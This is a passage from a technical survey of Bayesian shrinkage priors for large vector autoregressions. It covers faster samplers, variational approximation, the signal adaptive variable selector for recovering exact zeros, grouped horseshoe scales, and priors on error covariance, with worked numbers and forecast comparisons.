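At these speeds, 22,000 draws for 40 series would take about 30 days if the equations were drawn jointly and 17 hours if they were drawn one at a time. With 20 series, the corrected algorithm is 3.25 times slower than the faulty one. Its draws are also more correlated from round to round, since each equation's coefficients depend on the current values of the rest, but it gives much better results than the joint draw for the same computing time. The corrected results for the 2019 application differ little from the originals. *Corrigendum: Measuring uncertainty and its impact on the economy* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2022) also re-estimated a 2018 study that had used the faulty algorithm, and some results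 changed but the key findings held.

Another approach is to add to each equation, as predictors, the current values of the series listed before it. The errors are then independent across equations, so a computer can estimate all the equations in parallel. Gefang and colleagues use this form. Its drawback, according to Chopin, Fulop and colleagues (2026) in *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models*, is that the prior now applies to different coefficients, so the implied prior for the original ones depends on the order of the series.

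Chopin and colleagues use the rewritten equations only for the calculations and keep the prior on the original coefficients. For a monthly VAR with 15 series, nine lags and a Minnesota prior, their sampler produced about 14 times as many effectively independent draws of the coefficients per second as the corrected algorithm. They did not test the horseshoe, but their method should carry over to it, because the method needs independent normal priors for the coefficients and the horseshoe provides these once its scales are fixed.

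Two other approaches do not depend on the order of the series. *Large Order-Invariant Bayesian VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (2021) combines a Minnesota-type horseshoe with an order-invariant model, and its coefficient step also scales with N⁴. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026), in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, assume that a few common factors cause all the correlation between errors. Given the factors, the equations can be estimated separately, in any order. They use this method to estimate a 37-series VAR with a horseshoe prior.

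### More coefficients than observations

Separate equations can still be large. With 130 series and four lags, each has 520 coefficients, more than twice the number of quarters in a typical US data set. Bhattacharya and colleagues found a way to draw the coefficients by solving a system of T equations instead of factorizing a K × K matrix:

1. Draw trial coefficients u from the prior, N(0, D), and T independent standard normal errors.
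2. Calculate artificial data z = Xu/σ plus those errors.
3. Solve (XDX′/σ² + I)·w = y/σ − z for w, where I is the T × T identity matrix.
4. Set β = u + DX′w/σ.

The first two steps simulate a data set from the prior, and the last two correct the trial coefficients for the gap between the real data and the simulated data. With one coefficient, the result simplifies to

β = u + (1 − κ)·(b − b*)

where b is the real estimate and b* is the estimate from the artificial data. Since u and b* both average zero, β averages (1 − κ)·b, the posterior mean. Its variance works out at s²v/(s² + v), which is the posterior variance, so the method is exact.

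The new method's work is proportional to T²K instead of K³. For an equation with K = 84 coefficients and T = 240 observations, T²K is about 4.8 million and K³ about 0.6 million, so the usual method needs less computation. Even when K exceeds T, the new method may not be noticeably faster. Bhattacharya and colleagues timed 6,000 iterations of a horseshoe sampler with 100 observations. With 500 predictors, the two methods took about the same time, although K³ is 25 times T²K. With 5,000 predictors, the new method was more than 250 times faster. It therefore doesn't help a forecaster with a few dozen series, but it may save a great deal of time with several hundred.

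### Variational approximation

Even with these shortcuts, Gefang and colleagues consider simulation difficult, if not impossible, for VARs with 100 or more series, especially when a forecaster re-estimates the model every quarter. They replace simulation with variational Bayes, which uses optimization to find the distribution closest to the posterior within a simpler family. Distributions in this family treat blocks of unknowns, such as the coefficients and the local scales, as independent.

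For the horseshoe, the calculation follows the Gibbs steps but replaces random draws with averages. Let β̄_j and V_jj be the current mean and variance of β_j, and let E denote an average under the approximation. Two of the updates are

E(1/λ_j²) = 1 / {E(1/ν_j) + ½·E(1/τ²)·(β̄_j² + V_jj)}

E(1/ν_j) = 1 / {1 + E(1/λ_j²)}

Similar formulas update τ and ξ. The averages then give new prior variances for the coefficients, and the algorithm repeats until the approximation stops improving.

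Treating a coefficient as independent of its own scale makes the approximate posterior less accurate. In a one-coefficient example with an estimate of 3, a standard error of 1 and τ fixed at 1, the updates converge to a posterior mean of 2.41 and a standard deviation of 0.90, while the exact values are 2.21 and 1.13. The approximation leaves out much of the uncertainty about how far to shrink, which could make forecast distributions too narrow.

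Gefang and colleagues compared the method with simulation in a VAR of 10 US series. The two gave virtually identical results for some shrinkage priors and very close results for others. They found that the method also forecast well with 100 series, but simulation was not feasible at that size, so they could not check the approximation there.

*Approximate Bayesian inference and forecasting in huge-dimensional multi-country VARs* (Feldkircher, Huber and colleagues, 2021) estimates a VAR of 487 series from 38 countries with a horseshoe prior. Its hybrid method uses a fast approximation for the coefficients that probably matter least, those on other countries' series, and simulation for the coefficients on domestic series. Each equation has a separate global scale for each group of coefficients.

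### Faster samplers for indicators

Most of these shortcuts need only normal priors with known variances, so they also work for SSVS once its indicators are fixed. Gefang and colleagues derive variational updates for both SSVS and the horseshoe. When K is much larger than T, SSVS can take less computation per round than the horseshoe. Its prior variances take only two values, so the T × T matrix XDX′ changes only through the predictors whose indicators have just switched. If 10 of 5,000 indicators switch, the sampler updates the matrix for only those 10 predictors, whereas every local scale of the horseshoe changes in every round. Niloy Biswas, Lester Mackey and Xiao-Li Meng built a sampler on this idea in 2022.

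Exact-zero spikes have also become more practical. In *Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes*, Heaps, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) restrict a VAR to stable coefficients, which keep the forecast variance bounded as the horizon lengthens. Like Korobilis, they multiply each effect size by an indicator, so the number of continuous unknowns stays the same when indicators switch. They can therefore update all the effect sizes together with the No-U-Turn sampler, which uses the gradient of the log posterior to propose large moves. They still draw the indicators one at a time, so swaps between similar predictors could remain slow.

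Their application has 20 US series and four lags, with an indicator for each of the 1,520 cross lags. They ran two chains of 50,000 rounds, and the usual diagnostic plots gave no evidence of poor convergence. This VAR has nearly as many indicators as the 21-series example has coefficients, so the number of possible models alone is evidently no barrier.

### Gradient-based samplers and the horseshoe

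Horseshoe posteriors have computational problems of their own. The coefficient β_j varies within a narrow range around zero when its scale τλ_j is small and within a wide range when the scale is large, so a plot of the coefficient against the logarithm of its scale looks like a funnel. A gradient-based sampler needs small steps in the narrow part, which make it slow to explore the wide part. Piironen and Vehtari's regularized horseshoe reduces these problems by limiting how wide the funnel can become.

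The inverse-gamma Gibbs sampler has no step size to choose, but it can also mix slowly. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns that this can happen when the data contain little information about a local scale, and suggests slice sampling instead. The problem was mild in the paper's simulations, where the sampler needed at most about ten iterations to produce the equivalent of one independent draw.

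*Sensitivity Analysis of Priors in the Bayesian Dirichlet Auto-Regressive Moving Average Model* (Katz, Medina and Weiss, 2025) compares run times under different priors in a related time-series model for shares that add up to one, such as each stock-market sector's share of trading. It uses the gradient-based program Stan with the same settings for every prior.

| Prior | Minutes per chain |
|---|---|
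| Normal | 10 |
| Laplace | 12 |
| Horseshoe | 14 to 15 |
| Spike-and-slab | 20 |

Katz and colleagues attribute the horseshoe's extra time to the smaller steps its scales require, and the spike-and-slab prior's to the funnel shapes its indicators create. The setup favors continuous priors because gradient-based samplers cannot update binary variables directly. The comparison also measures time per chain rather than per independent draw, so it could miss slow mixing. Even so, the spike-and-slab prior took only about 40% longer than the horseshoe. For models of moderate size, computing time alone is therefore a weak reason to rule out indicators.

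## Recovering exact zeros from a continuous posterior

A forecaster who uses a continuous prior such as the horseshoe can still set coefficients to zero after estimation. Shrinkage expresses a belief about how large the coefficients are, while selection is a decision to drop predictors that depends on what the forecaster gains by dropping them. For example, a forecaster may believe that all 84 lags affect GDP growth a little and still report an equation with only seven of them, because it predicts almost as well. Hahn and Carvalho (2014), in *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models*, argue for treating shrinkage and selection separately.

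Exact zeros are useful because people can read and discuss an equation with seven predictors, and because zeros can make forecasts more accurate. Hauzenberger, Huber and Onorante (2020), in *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models*, point out that the leftover uncertainty about thousands of near-zero coefficients adds up. If the predictors are uncorrelated and have unit variance, each coefficient adds its posterior variance to the forecast variance. Suppose the error variance is 1 and each coefficient has a posterior standard deviation of 0.02. In a VAR with three series and five lags, the 15 coefficients of an equation add 0.006. With 165 series, the 825 coefficients add 0.33, which makes the forecast distribution about 15% wider.

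This extra width is a mistake only if the coefficients are closer to zero than the posterior allows. If the prior is right, the width correctly measures the forecaster's uncertainty.

### The sparsest equation that predicts almost as well

Hahn and Carvalho start from any posterior and look for a sparse vector β* to use for prediction. They charge a price ρ for each non-zero coefficient and add the average squared forecast error. Let k* be the number of non-zero coefficients in β*, β̄ the posterior mean, and ‖·‖² a sum of squares. Averaging over the posterior and the future errors gives

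expected loss = ρ·k* + (1/T)·‖Xβ̄ − Xβ*‖² + terms that do not depend on β*

The sparse equation therefore has to reproduce the fitted values of the full model, Xβ̄, rather than the noisy data. With ρ = 0 the best choice is the posterior mean, and a large enough ρ sets every coefficient to zero.

Finding the exact minimum is impractical with more than about 30 predictors, because k* counts the nonzero coefficients and the search therefore runs over 2^K possible subsets. Hahn and Carvalho replace ρ·k* with ρ·Σ_j |β*_j|/|β̄_j|. Each term of that sum is 1 if a coefficient stays at its posterior mean and 0 if it is dropped, so the two penalties agree in those cases. The new problem is a version of the adaptive lasso, which penalizes small coefficients more than large ones. Standard software solves it for all values of ρ at once and returns a short list of candidate equations.

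To choose from the list, they calculate the share of variance that each sparse equation explains:

R²(β*) = S/(S + σ² + D)

Here S is the variance of the full model's predictions, σ² is the error variance, and D is the average squared gap between the full and sparse predictions. All three vary across posterior draws, so R²(β*) has a posterior distribution. Hahn and Carvalho suggest reporting the smallest equation whose 90% interval for R²(β*) contains the full model's posterior mean R².

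They tried the rule on US crime data with 47 observations and 15 predictors, and it chose the same seven predictors under a horseshoe prior and under two priors with inclusion indicators. Keeping every predictor with an inclusion probability above one half instead gave seven under one indicator prior and eleven under the other. Four of the eleven had probabilities of 0.51 or 0.52, and including them raised the least-squares R² only from 82.6% to 85.4%.

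### The signal adaptive variable selector

A forecaster who re-estimates a model every quarter would have to repeat that choice each time. Ray and Bhattacharya (2018), in *Signal Adaptive Variable Selector for the Horseshoe Prior*, offer a formula with nothing left to choose:

β*_j = sign(β̄_j) · max{ |β̄_j| − 1/(β̄_j²·‖X_j‖²), 0 }

The term ‖X_j‖² is the sum of squares of predictor j, which equals T if the predictor has unit variance. The formula sets a coefficient to zero if |β̄_j|³·‖X_j‖² is at most 1, and otherwise moves it slightly towards zero.

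With 240 quarters, the cut-off for |β̄_j| is 0.16. For a posterior mean of 0.30, the formula subtracts 1/(0.09 × 240) = 0.046, leaving 0.254. For a posterior mean of 0.10, it would subtract 0.42, which is more than the coefficient, so the result is zero.

The cut-off depends on the predictors' units. If the forecaster multiplies the first predictor by ten, its coefficient falls to 0.03 and its sum of squares rises to 24,000. The product is now 0.65, so the selector drops the predictor it kept before. Hauzenberger and colleagues avoid this by scaling every series to a standard deviation of 1.

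The formula comes from the adaptive lasso with a penalty of 1/β̄_j² on each coefficient. Ray and Bhattacharya start the usual algorithm at the posterior mean and stop after one step, because they found that it almost always converges by then. That step treats each coefficient separately, which can remove a real effect when predictors are highly correlated. Suppose two nearly identical interest rates share an effect of 0.30, with a posterior mean of 0.15 each. Both fall below the cut-off, so the whole effect disappears. Updating the coefficients one after the other would instead drop the first rate and keep the second at about 0.11.

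Ray and Bhattacharya's simulations suggest that moderate correlation between predictors does little harm to the selector. One design had 200 observations and 500 predictors, of which 10 mattered. With independent predictors, the selector found exactly the right set in 64% of samples, compared with 96% for a Bayesian search for the most probable model. With a correlation of 0.7 between neighboring predictors, the figures were 72% and 64%. With a correlation of 0.9, neither method ever found the exact set, and the selector identified 55% of the useful predictors on average.

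The selector works with any prior and any way of computing the posterior mean, which is why *Variational inference for large Bayesian vector autoregressions* (2022) uses it to compare estimation methods.

### Zeros in every draw of a VAR

Applying the selector to the posterior mean gives one sparse equation and no measure of uncertainty. *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models* (Huber, Koop and Onorante, 2019) applies it to every posterior draw instead. The zeros then differ across draws, so the forecast averages over many sparse equations, much as Bayesian model averaging does. The share of draws in which a coefficient is nonzero serves as its inclusion probability. If most draws give nearly all of the effect to one of the two interest rates, the selector keeps that one.

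Hauzenberger and colleagues use the same idea in large VARs. They start from a natural conjugate version of the Minnesota prior, which is fast but cannot shrink cross lags more than own lags. The selector makes up for this by multiplying the penalty by ρ·r² for lag r of another series and by ρ·(r−1)² for own lags, so the first own lag has no penalty and always stays. With ρ = 1 and 240 quarters, the cut-off is 0.16 for a first cross lag and 0.41 for a fourth. They also set elements of the inverse error covariance matrix to zero, using a similar penalty.

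The simulations used VARs with five lags and compared the estimated coefficients with the true ones. The table shows the mean absolute error with 240 observations, divided by the error of the same Minnesota VAR without the selector.

| Series | True coefficients equal to zero | Selector, ρ = 1 | SSVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
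| 30 | 60% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 10% | 1.09 | 1.08 |

The selector more than halved the error in sparse models but slightly increased it in the large dense one, where it set many small but real coefficients to zero. With 30 series and only 80 observations, SSVS had errors 1.4 to 1.6 times those of the plain Minnesota VAR. Hauzenberger and colleagues suspect slow mixing is the cause. Applying the selector to each draw gave the same point estimates as applying it only to the posterior median, and running the lasso algorithm to convergence did not change them.

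Hauzenberger and colleagues forecast US GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate from 1990 to 2018 with VARs of 3, 21 and 165 series. The point forecasts were mixed. One quarter ahead, the selector with ρ = 0.5 cut the interest-rate error of the 21-series VAR by 40% but raised the GDP error by 11%. They attribute much of the interest-rate gain to the years when the rate was stuck near zero.

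The next table gives total log predictive scores for the three variables jointly, as a difference from the three-series Minnesota VAR. The 165-series rows use the middle of three settings for the prior's tightness.

| Series | Quarters ahead | No selector | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 20.0 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 10.9 |
| 21 | 4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| 21 | 8 | −1.7 | 8.4 | 13.8 | 18.0 |
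| 165 | 1 | 6.3 | 8.6 | −8.8 | −12.9 |
| 165 | 4 | 5.5 | 14.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 165 | 8 | −0.5 | 9.2 | 1.3 | −0.6 |

A light penalty improved the forecasts in every row, and the best value of ρ rose with the horizon in the 21-series VAR. The recommended default, ρ = 1, made the one-quarter forecasts of both VARs worse than they were without a selector, and a forecaster in 1990 would not have known which value to use instead.

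The selector improves forecast distributions that are too wide and worsens those that are too narrow. Hauzenberger and colleagues rescaled the forecast errors so that their variance would be 1 if the model were well calibrated. For one-year interest rate forecasts from a 165-series VAR, the variance was 0.16 without the selector, meaning the distributions were far too wide, and about 0.5 with it. Inflation forecasts were already too narrow. The selector narrowed them further, and their scores dropped sharply when prices fell in late 2008. These VARs assume constant error variances, so the selector may partly be making up for the models' failure to adjust to the calmer decades after the volatile 1970s.

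### Coefficients that change over time

Huber and colleagues work with VARs that do allow the error variances to change, and whose coefficients drift as well. They write each coefficient as

β_j(t) = β_j(0) + ω_j·z_j(t)

where z_j(t) is a random walk that starts at zero and has steps of variance 1. The selector acts on both β_j(0) and ω_j in every draw. If it sets only ω_j to zero, the coefficient is constant, and if it sets both to zero, the predictor drops out. Small values of ω_j matter because drift accumulates. With ω_j = 0.01, the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.14 around its starting value after 200 quarters.

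In simulations with 30 predictors, 400 observations and 90% zeros, the selector reduced the mean absolute error by 15% under the horseshoe prior and by 59% under the Bayesian lasso. The reduction was smaller under the horseshoe because it had already pulled the noise close to zero. When only 30% of the parameters were zero, the selector changed the horseshoe's error by less than 2% and increased the error of the Dirichlet-Laplace prior by 6%.

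Their US forecasts run from 1997 to 2017. The table shows one-quarter-ahead root mean squared errors under the horseshoe prior, relative to a large VAR with constant coefficients.

| Series | GDP: without → with selector | Inflation: without → with selector | Federal funds rate: without → with selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 → 0.53 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.83 → 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.62 → 0.49 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.82 → 0.78 |
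| 20 | 0.84 → 0.53 | 1.02 → 0.95 | 1.21 → 1.04 |

The selector helped the 20-series model most, which had forecast badly without it. Even with the selector, that model forecast none of the three variables better than the three-series model. The selector mostly offset the accuracy lost by adding series, although the eight-series model with the selector forecast GDP and the interest rate slightly better than the three-series model.

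Of the lag coefficients in the equations for the three variables, only the one on the first lag of the one-year Treasury rate in the federal funds rate equation survived in every draw. Many others survived in some draws, and applying the selector only to the posterior mean could not have shown this.

As in the study with constant coefficients, the selector improved log scores in expansions and worsened them in recessions. During the 2008–09 recession, it slightly improved the point forecasts from the eight- and 20-series models, so the lower log scores came from forecast distributions that were too narrow.

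### What a sparsified draw represents

A posterior draw with some coefficients set to zero is no longer a draw from the original posterior. *Posterior Projection for Inference in Constrained Spaces* (2018) gives a test for methods that map draws into a restricted set. Dividing the distribution of the modified draws by the likelihood gives the prior that would have produced that distribution. The modified draws come from an ordinary posterior only if that prior does not depend on the data.

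A simplified selector fails this test. Suppose the prior is flat, the standard error is 0.1, and the selector sets draws between −0.16 and 0.16 to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It sets 89% of the draws to zero if the estimate is 0, and 34% if the estimate is 0.2. Dividing by the likelihood shows that the implied prior puts almost three times as much weight on zero, relative to other values, when the estimate is 0.2 as when it is 0. A prior chosen in advance cannot change with the estimate, so the share of nonzero draws is not a true posterior inclusion probability.

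Both VAR studies describe their method as approximate. Huber and colleagues add that each draw keeps the full model's error variance, and that a forecaster could redraw it after setting coefficients to zero. Without this step, the error term does not absorb the variation that the dropped predictors explained, which is one reason the forecasts are narrow.

Their main defense relies on *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization* (Woody, Carvalho and Murray, 2019). A sparse summary is a function of the coefficients, so it has its own posterior, and computing the summary for each draw gives samples from that posterior. The method uses the outcomes only once, to estimate the full model. Re-estimating the equation with only the selected predictors would use the outcomes twice and make the intervals too narrow. Woody and colleagues project every draw onto one fixed set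 of predictors, while the VAR studies let the set differ between draws so that the results also reflect uncertainty about the set.

This defense is convincing for describing a model but weaker for forecasting, because the next observation depends on the coefficients themselves and the summary omits part of their effect. Hahn and Carvalho and Woody and colleagues both treat the omitted part as additional noise, the term D. Using the horseshoe on the crime data, Woody and colleagues find that a six-predictor summary makes forecast intervals about 5% wider. The VAR studies drop the omitted part, which makes the intervals narrower. The justification for dropping it is the forecasting results, which are good in calm periods and poor in crises.

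Pal and Ghosal (2024), in *Coverage of Credible Sets for Regression under Variable Selection*, ask instead how often intervals from sparsified draws contain the true coefficient. They use a plain normal prior, apply a lasso-type step to each draw, and let the sample grow while the number of predictors stays fixed. If a predictor is uncorrelated with the others and its coefficient is not zero, the intervals contain the truth less often than their nominal level. Building the intervals at a suitably higher level corrects this exactly. Lags of economic series are correlated, so a VAR does not meet the condition.

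A forecaster can avoid the objection by building the zeros into the prior. *Bayesian Inference with the l1-ball Prior* (2020) starts from a continuous distribution and projects it onto the set of vectors whose absolute values sum to at most a given limit. The projection sets some coefficients exactly to zero, so applying Bayes' rule gives a posterior with exact zeros.

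## Adapting shrinkage priors to vector autoregressions

The standard horseshoe gives every coefficient in a VAR the same prior distribution. The Minnesota prior treats own and cross lags differently but shrinks all coefficients of the same type equally. Several newer priors combine the two approaches. They differ in which coefficients share a scale, and in whether they apply to the coefficients that produce the forecast or to a rearranged set that is faster to estimate.

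### One global scale for two kinds of coefficient

Gruber and Kastner illustrate the problem with a simulated one-lag VAR in which every own-lag coefficient is nonzero but only one cross-lag coefficient is. The standard horseshoe shrinks the own lags too much and the cross lags too little.

Piironen and Vehtari's formula for the global scale shows why. With 21 series, this pattern has 22 non-zero coefficients out of 441, so the formula gives a global scale of 22/419, or 0.053 standard errors. At that scale, the expected share of non-zero coefficients under the prior is 5% for own lags and cross lags alike. That amounts to about one of the 21 own lags and 21 of the 420 cross lags, whereas the pattern has 21 non-zero own lags and one non-zero cross lag.

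The local scales correct only part of this. With τ at 0.053 standard errors, the horseshoe keeps about 26% of an own-lag estimate three standard errors from zero, but it would keep 74% if τ were one standard error. If the estimate for a useless cross lag happens to lie two standard errors from zero, the horseshoe keeps 7% of it, compared with 0.4% if τ matched one signal among 420. Own lags ten standard errors from zero are barely shrunk whether τ is 0.053 or one standard error, so the problem mainly affects own lags with moderate evidence.

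### Scales for groups of coefficients

The obvious remedy is to let smaller groups of coefficients share a scale. Let β_j be the coefficient on lag r of series k in the equation for series i. Huber and Feldkircher (2019), in *Adaptive Shrinkage in Bayesian Vector Autoregressive Models*, start from the normal-gamma prior and add scales for whole regions of the coefficient matrix. Their variants replace the prior variance τ²λ_j² with one of these:

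- τ_i²λ_j², with one scale for each equation
- τ_kr²λ_j², with one scale for each predictor, shared by all equations
- τ_r²λ_j², with one scale for each lag, where 1/τ_r² = δ₁·δ₂·…·δ_r and each δ has a gamma prior

*Implications of macroeconomic volatility in the Euro area* (2018) points out that the lag-specific variance falls as the lag r increases if every δ exceeds 1. If every δ is 2, the variance halves with each extra lag. The Minnesota prior instead sets the variance at the second lag to a quarter of its value at the first.

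None of these groupings separates own lags from cross lags. In the 21-series VAR with four lags, grouping by equation puts 4 own-lag coefficients with 80 cross-lag coefficients, and grouping by lag puts 21 with 420.

Chan (2019), in *Minnesota-Type Adaptive Hierarchical Priors for Large Bayesian VARs*, keeps them apart by adding a local scale to the Minnesota variances:

own lag: β_j ~ N(m_j, a_own · λ_j² / r²)

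cross lag: β_j ~ N(0, (a_cross · λ_j² / r²) · (σ_i²/σ_k²))

Here m_j is the Minnesota prior mean. Fixing every λ_j at 1 gives the Minnesota prior. Dropping the terms in r and σ and setting a_own = a_cross = τ² gives an ordinary global-local prior. Chan gives λ_j² a gamma distribution, and *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) describes a horseshoe version with half-Cauchy local scales. Korobilis and Pettenuzzo (2016), in *Adaptive Minnesota Prior for High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, earlier proposed estimating a separate shrinkage intensity for each coefficient.

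Chan estimated the two constants on 23 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2018.

| Prior | a_own | a_cross |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-gamma, one shared scale | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| Minnesota | 0.093 | 0.0028 |
| Minnesota with local scales | 0.041 | 0.0006 |

Separating the constants raises the own-lag value 58-fold and barely changes the cross-lag value. Cross lags outnumber own lags by 22 to 1 in this VAR, so they dominate the estimate when both share a scale.

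Both constants are smaller with local scales, but the prior isn't tighter for every coefficient. In Chan's scaling, λ_j² has a mean of 4, but its median is about 0.17 at the estimated gamma shape of 0.15. For the first lag of another series in the same units, the median prior standard deviation is therefore about 0.01, compared with 0.05 under the Minnesota prior. A few coefficients have much larger prior standard deviations.

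Gruber and Kastner go further and give each lag's own coefficients one shared scale and its cross coefficients another. They call this a semi-global prior. A VAR with p lags has 2p groups, and for the horseshoe the prior is

β_j ~ N(0, τ_g²λ_j²), with λ_j and τ_g both half-Cauchy

where g is the group that contains β_j. The Gibbs sampler changes only in the draw of the shared scales. It now draws each τ_g² from

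IG((n_g + 1)/2, 1/ξ_g + ½·Σ β_j²/λ_j²)

where the sum covers only the n_g coefficients in the group. Strong own lags can then no longer loosen the shrinkage of the cross lags. The forecaster also doesn't have to fix how fast the variance falls with the lag, or to estimate error variances beforehand to correct for units.

The table counts the shared scales in a VAR with 21 series and four lags.

| Prior | Coefficients that share a scale | Number of shared scales | Separates own from cross lags |
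|---|---|---|---|
| Standard horseshoe | all | 1 | no |
| Equation-specific | one equation | 21 | no |
| Predictor-specific | one predictor in every equation | 84 | no |
| Lag-specific | one lag | 4 | no |
| Chan | all own lags, or all cross lags | 2 | yes |
| Semi-global | own or cross lags at one lag | 8 | yes |

The same grouping works for SSVS, with a separate inclusion probability q for each group. Estimating q helps only if several coefficients share it. If each coefficient had its own q with a beta prior, the other coefficients would provide no information about that q, and the beta prior would affect inclusion only through its mean.

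The Dirichlet-Laplace prior needs a different change. Under its usual gamma prior for τ, the products φ_j·τ are independent gamma variables, so τ does not pool information across coefficients. Gruber and Kastner therefore estimate a separate parameter a for each group.

On 21 US series, the semi-global scales reproduced much of the Minnesota pattern, although the prior does not impose it. Shrinkage was stronger for cross lags than for own lags at every lag, and it increased with the lag. Compared with the standard horseshoe, grouping changed little at the first lag, where every prior found many own-lag signals. At lags two to four, however, the own-lag coefficients scored between 0.77 and 0.82 under the standard horseshoe and between 0.30 and 0.46 under the semi-global one, on a scale from 0 (dense) to 1 (sparse). The cross-lag coefficients became slightly sparser with grouping.

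The rate at which the variance falls with the lag can also be estimated. Kim and Kim (2026) do this in *Bayesian Generalized Network Autoregressive Model with Structured Shrinkage and Persistence Priors* for series on a known network, such as wind speeds at connected weather stations. They replace 1/r² with 1/r^c and estimate c from the data, allowing five values between 1 and 3. They also split each own-lag coefficient into a part common to all the series and a deviation from it. The prior shrinks the deviations towards zero, which pulls each own-lag coefficient towards the common value and suits coefficients that are mostly large.

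### Reduced-form or structural-form coefficients

A VAR in reduced form predicts each series from past values only, so its coefficients give the one-quarter forecast directly. The structural form also predicts each series from the current values of the series that come before it in the ordering, as in the rewritten equations in the section on computation. The two forms fit the data equally well, but a prior that favors zero coefficients in one form doesn't favor them in the other.

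Two series are enough to show this. Let y₁ be inflation and y₂ an interest rate, with the reduced form

y₁(t) = 0.8·y₁(t−1) + e₁(t)

y₂(t) = 0.5·y₂(t−1) + 0.5·e₁(t) + e₂(t)

Neither series' past helps to predict the other, so both cross lags are zero. Replacing e₁(t) by y₁(t) − 0.8·y₁(t−1) gives the structural equation for the interest rate:

y₂(t) = 0.5·y₁(t) − 0.4·y₁(t−1) + 0.5·y₂(t−1) + e₂(t)

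The cross lag is now −0.4. A prior that pulls it to zero would be wrong here, because the interest rate responds only to the unexpected part of inflation. Now suppose that the interest rate responds to current inflation as a whole:

y₂(t) = 0.5·y₁(t) + 0.5·y₂(t−1) + e₂(t)

The structural cross lag is zero, but the reduced-form one is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, because last quarter's inflation predicts this quarter's.

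The choice also changes how tight the prior is. The reduced-form cross lag of y₂ equals its structural cross lag plus d times the own lag of y₁, where d is the contemporaneous coefficient, 0.5 in this example. With Gruber and Kastner's Minnesota constants on the structural form, the first cross lag has a prior standard deviation of 0.063 and the first own lag 0.40. The implied standard deviation of the reduced-form cross lag is √(0.004 + 0.25 × 0.16), or 0.21, more than three times that of the structural cross lag.

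Gruber and Kastner put normal priors on all the structural and contemporaneous coefficients and simulated the implied prior on the reduced-form coefficients. This prior stayed normal for the first series, but its tails became heavier with each later one. The order of the series therefore matters, as Chopin and colleagues warn. If the prior is placed directly on the reduced form, the order still affects the model of the errors but not the prior on the lag coefficients.

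Speed is the main argument for the structural form. Chan used it to obtain 10,000 draws for 25 series and four lags in 2.9 minutes, compared with 8.2 minutes for the 2019 reduced-form algorithm. With 100 series, the times were 72 and 90 minutes. Bognanni showed that this reduced-form algorithm is faulty, and the corrected version is slower, so the real gap is larger.

There is little evidence on whether structural or reduced-form coefficients give better forecasts. Gruber and Kastner cite an application to stock returns in which several shrinkage priors forecast better when placed on reduced-form coefficients. They also warn that studies often differ in form as well as in prior. For example, Cross, Hou and Poon favored a Minnesota prior over global-local priors using structural coefficients, while Huber and Feldkircher found the opposite using reduced-form coefficients.

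### Priors on the error covariance

A forecast distribution also needs the variances and correlations of the errors. Gruber and Kastner write each series' error as a weighted sum of the errors of the series listed before it, plus a part of its own, like 0.5·e₁(t) + e₂(t) in the example. With 21 series there are 210 such weights. The variance of each series' own part is exp(h_i(t)), where

h_i(t) = μ_i + ρ_i·(h_i(t−1) − μ_i) + ψ_i·η_i(t)

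and η_i(t) is a standard normal shock. If h_i rises by 1, the standard deviation rises by 65%. With ρ_i = 0.9 it would still be 39% above normal a year later. Forecast distributions therefore widen after turbulent quarters, and those quarters count for less when the sampler estimates the lag coefficients.

The 210 weights can overfit just as lag coefficients do. Suppose all of them are truly zero, each series' own part has a variance of 1, and the sample has 80 quarters. Under a flat prior, each weight has a posterior variance of about 1/80. The error of the last series contains 20 of the weights, so uncertainty about them adds about 0.25 to its forecast variance. The estimated weights also differ from zero by chance, which adds about as much again and creates false correlations that distort the joint forecast.

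Gruber and Kastner tested this on their US data by changing only the prior on the weights. Replacing a horseshoe with independent normal priors of variance 10 lowered the total log predictive score by 39 to 105 points across every combination of 11 priors on the lag coefficients and three lag lengths. A normal prior with one estimated variance for all the weights was usually even worse. They infer that a few of the contemporaneous links are strong and that a single scale shrinks them too much. The wide normal prior, which Huber and Feldkircher's comparison used for these weights, may also partly explain why the Minnesota prior did poorly there.

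*Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models* (2025) uses a prior that doesn't depend on the order of the series. It splits the covariance matrix into standard deviations, which have half-Cauchy priors, and a correlation matrix, which has an LKJ prior, a standard distribution for such matrices. But the LKJ prior has no local scales, so it cannot leave a few strong correlations alone while shrinking the rest.

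### A factor model for the inverse covariance

Dunson (2026), in *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series*, puts the shrinkage on the precision matrix Ω, the inverse of the error covariance matrix. An off-diagonal element of Ω is zero if the errors of two series are unrelated once the errors of all the others are known. The model is

Ω = LL′ + Δ

where L is a matrix of loadings with one row for each series and one column for each factor, and Δ is diagonal. With 100 series and 25 factors, 2,500 loadings describe 4,950 pairs of series. A Dirichlet-Laplace prior shrinks the loadings, and the sampler estimates Ω jointly with the lag coefficients.

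Dunson applied the model to 100 quarters of data on 100 US series, from 1996 to 2020. The 95% interval for the direct link excluded zero for only 26 of the 4,950 pairs. Among the federal funds rate and the four Treasury rates, only adjacent maturities had direct links, although the correlations between all pairs ranged from 0.28 to 0.95. A chain of links between neighbors makes every pair correlated, so these relations are sparse in the precision matrix but dense in the covariance matrix.

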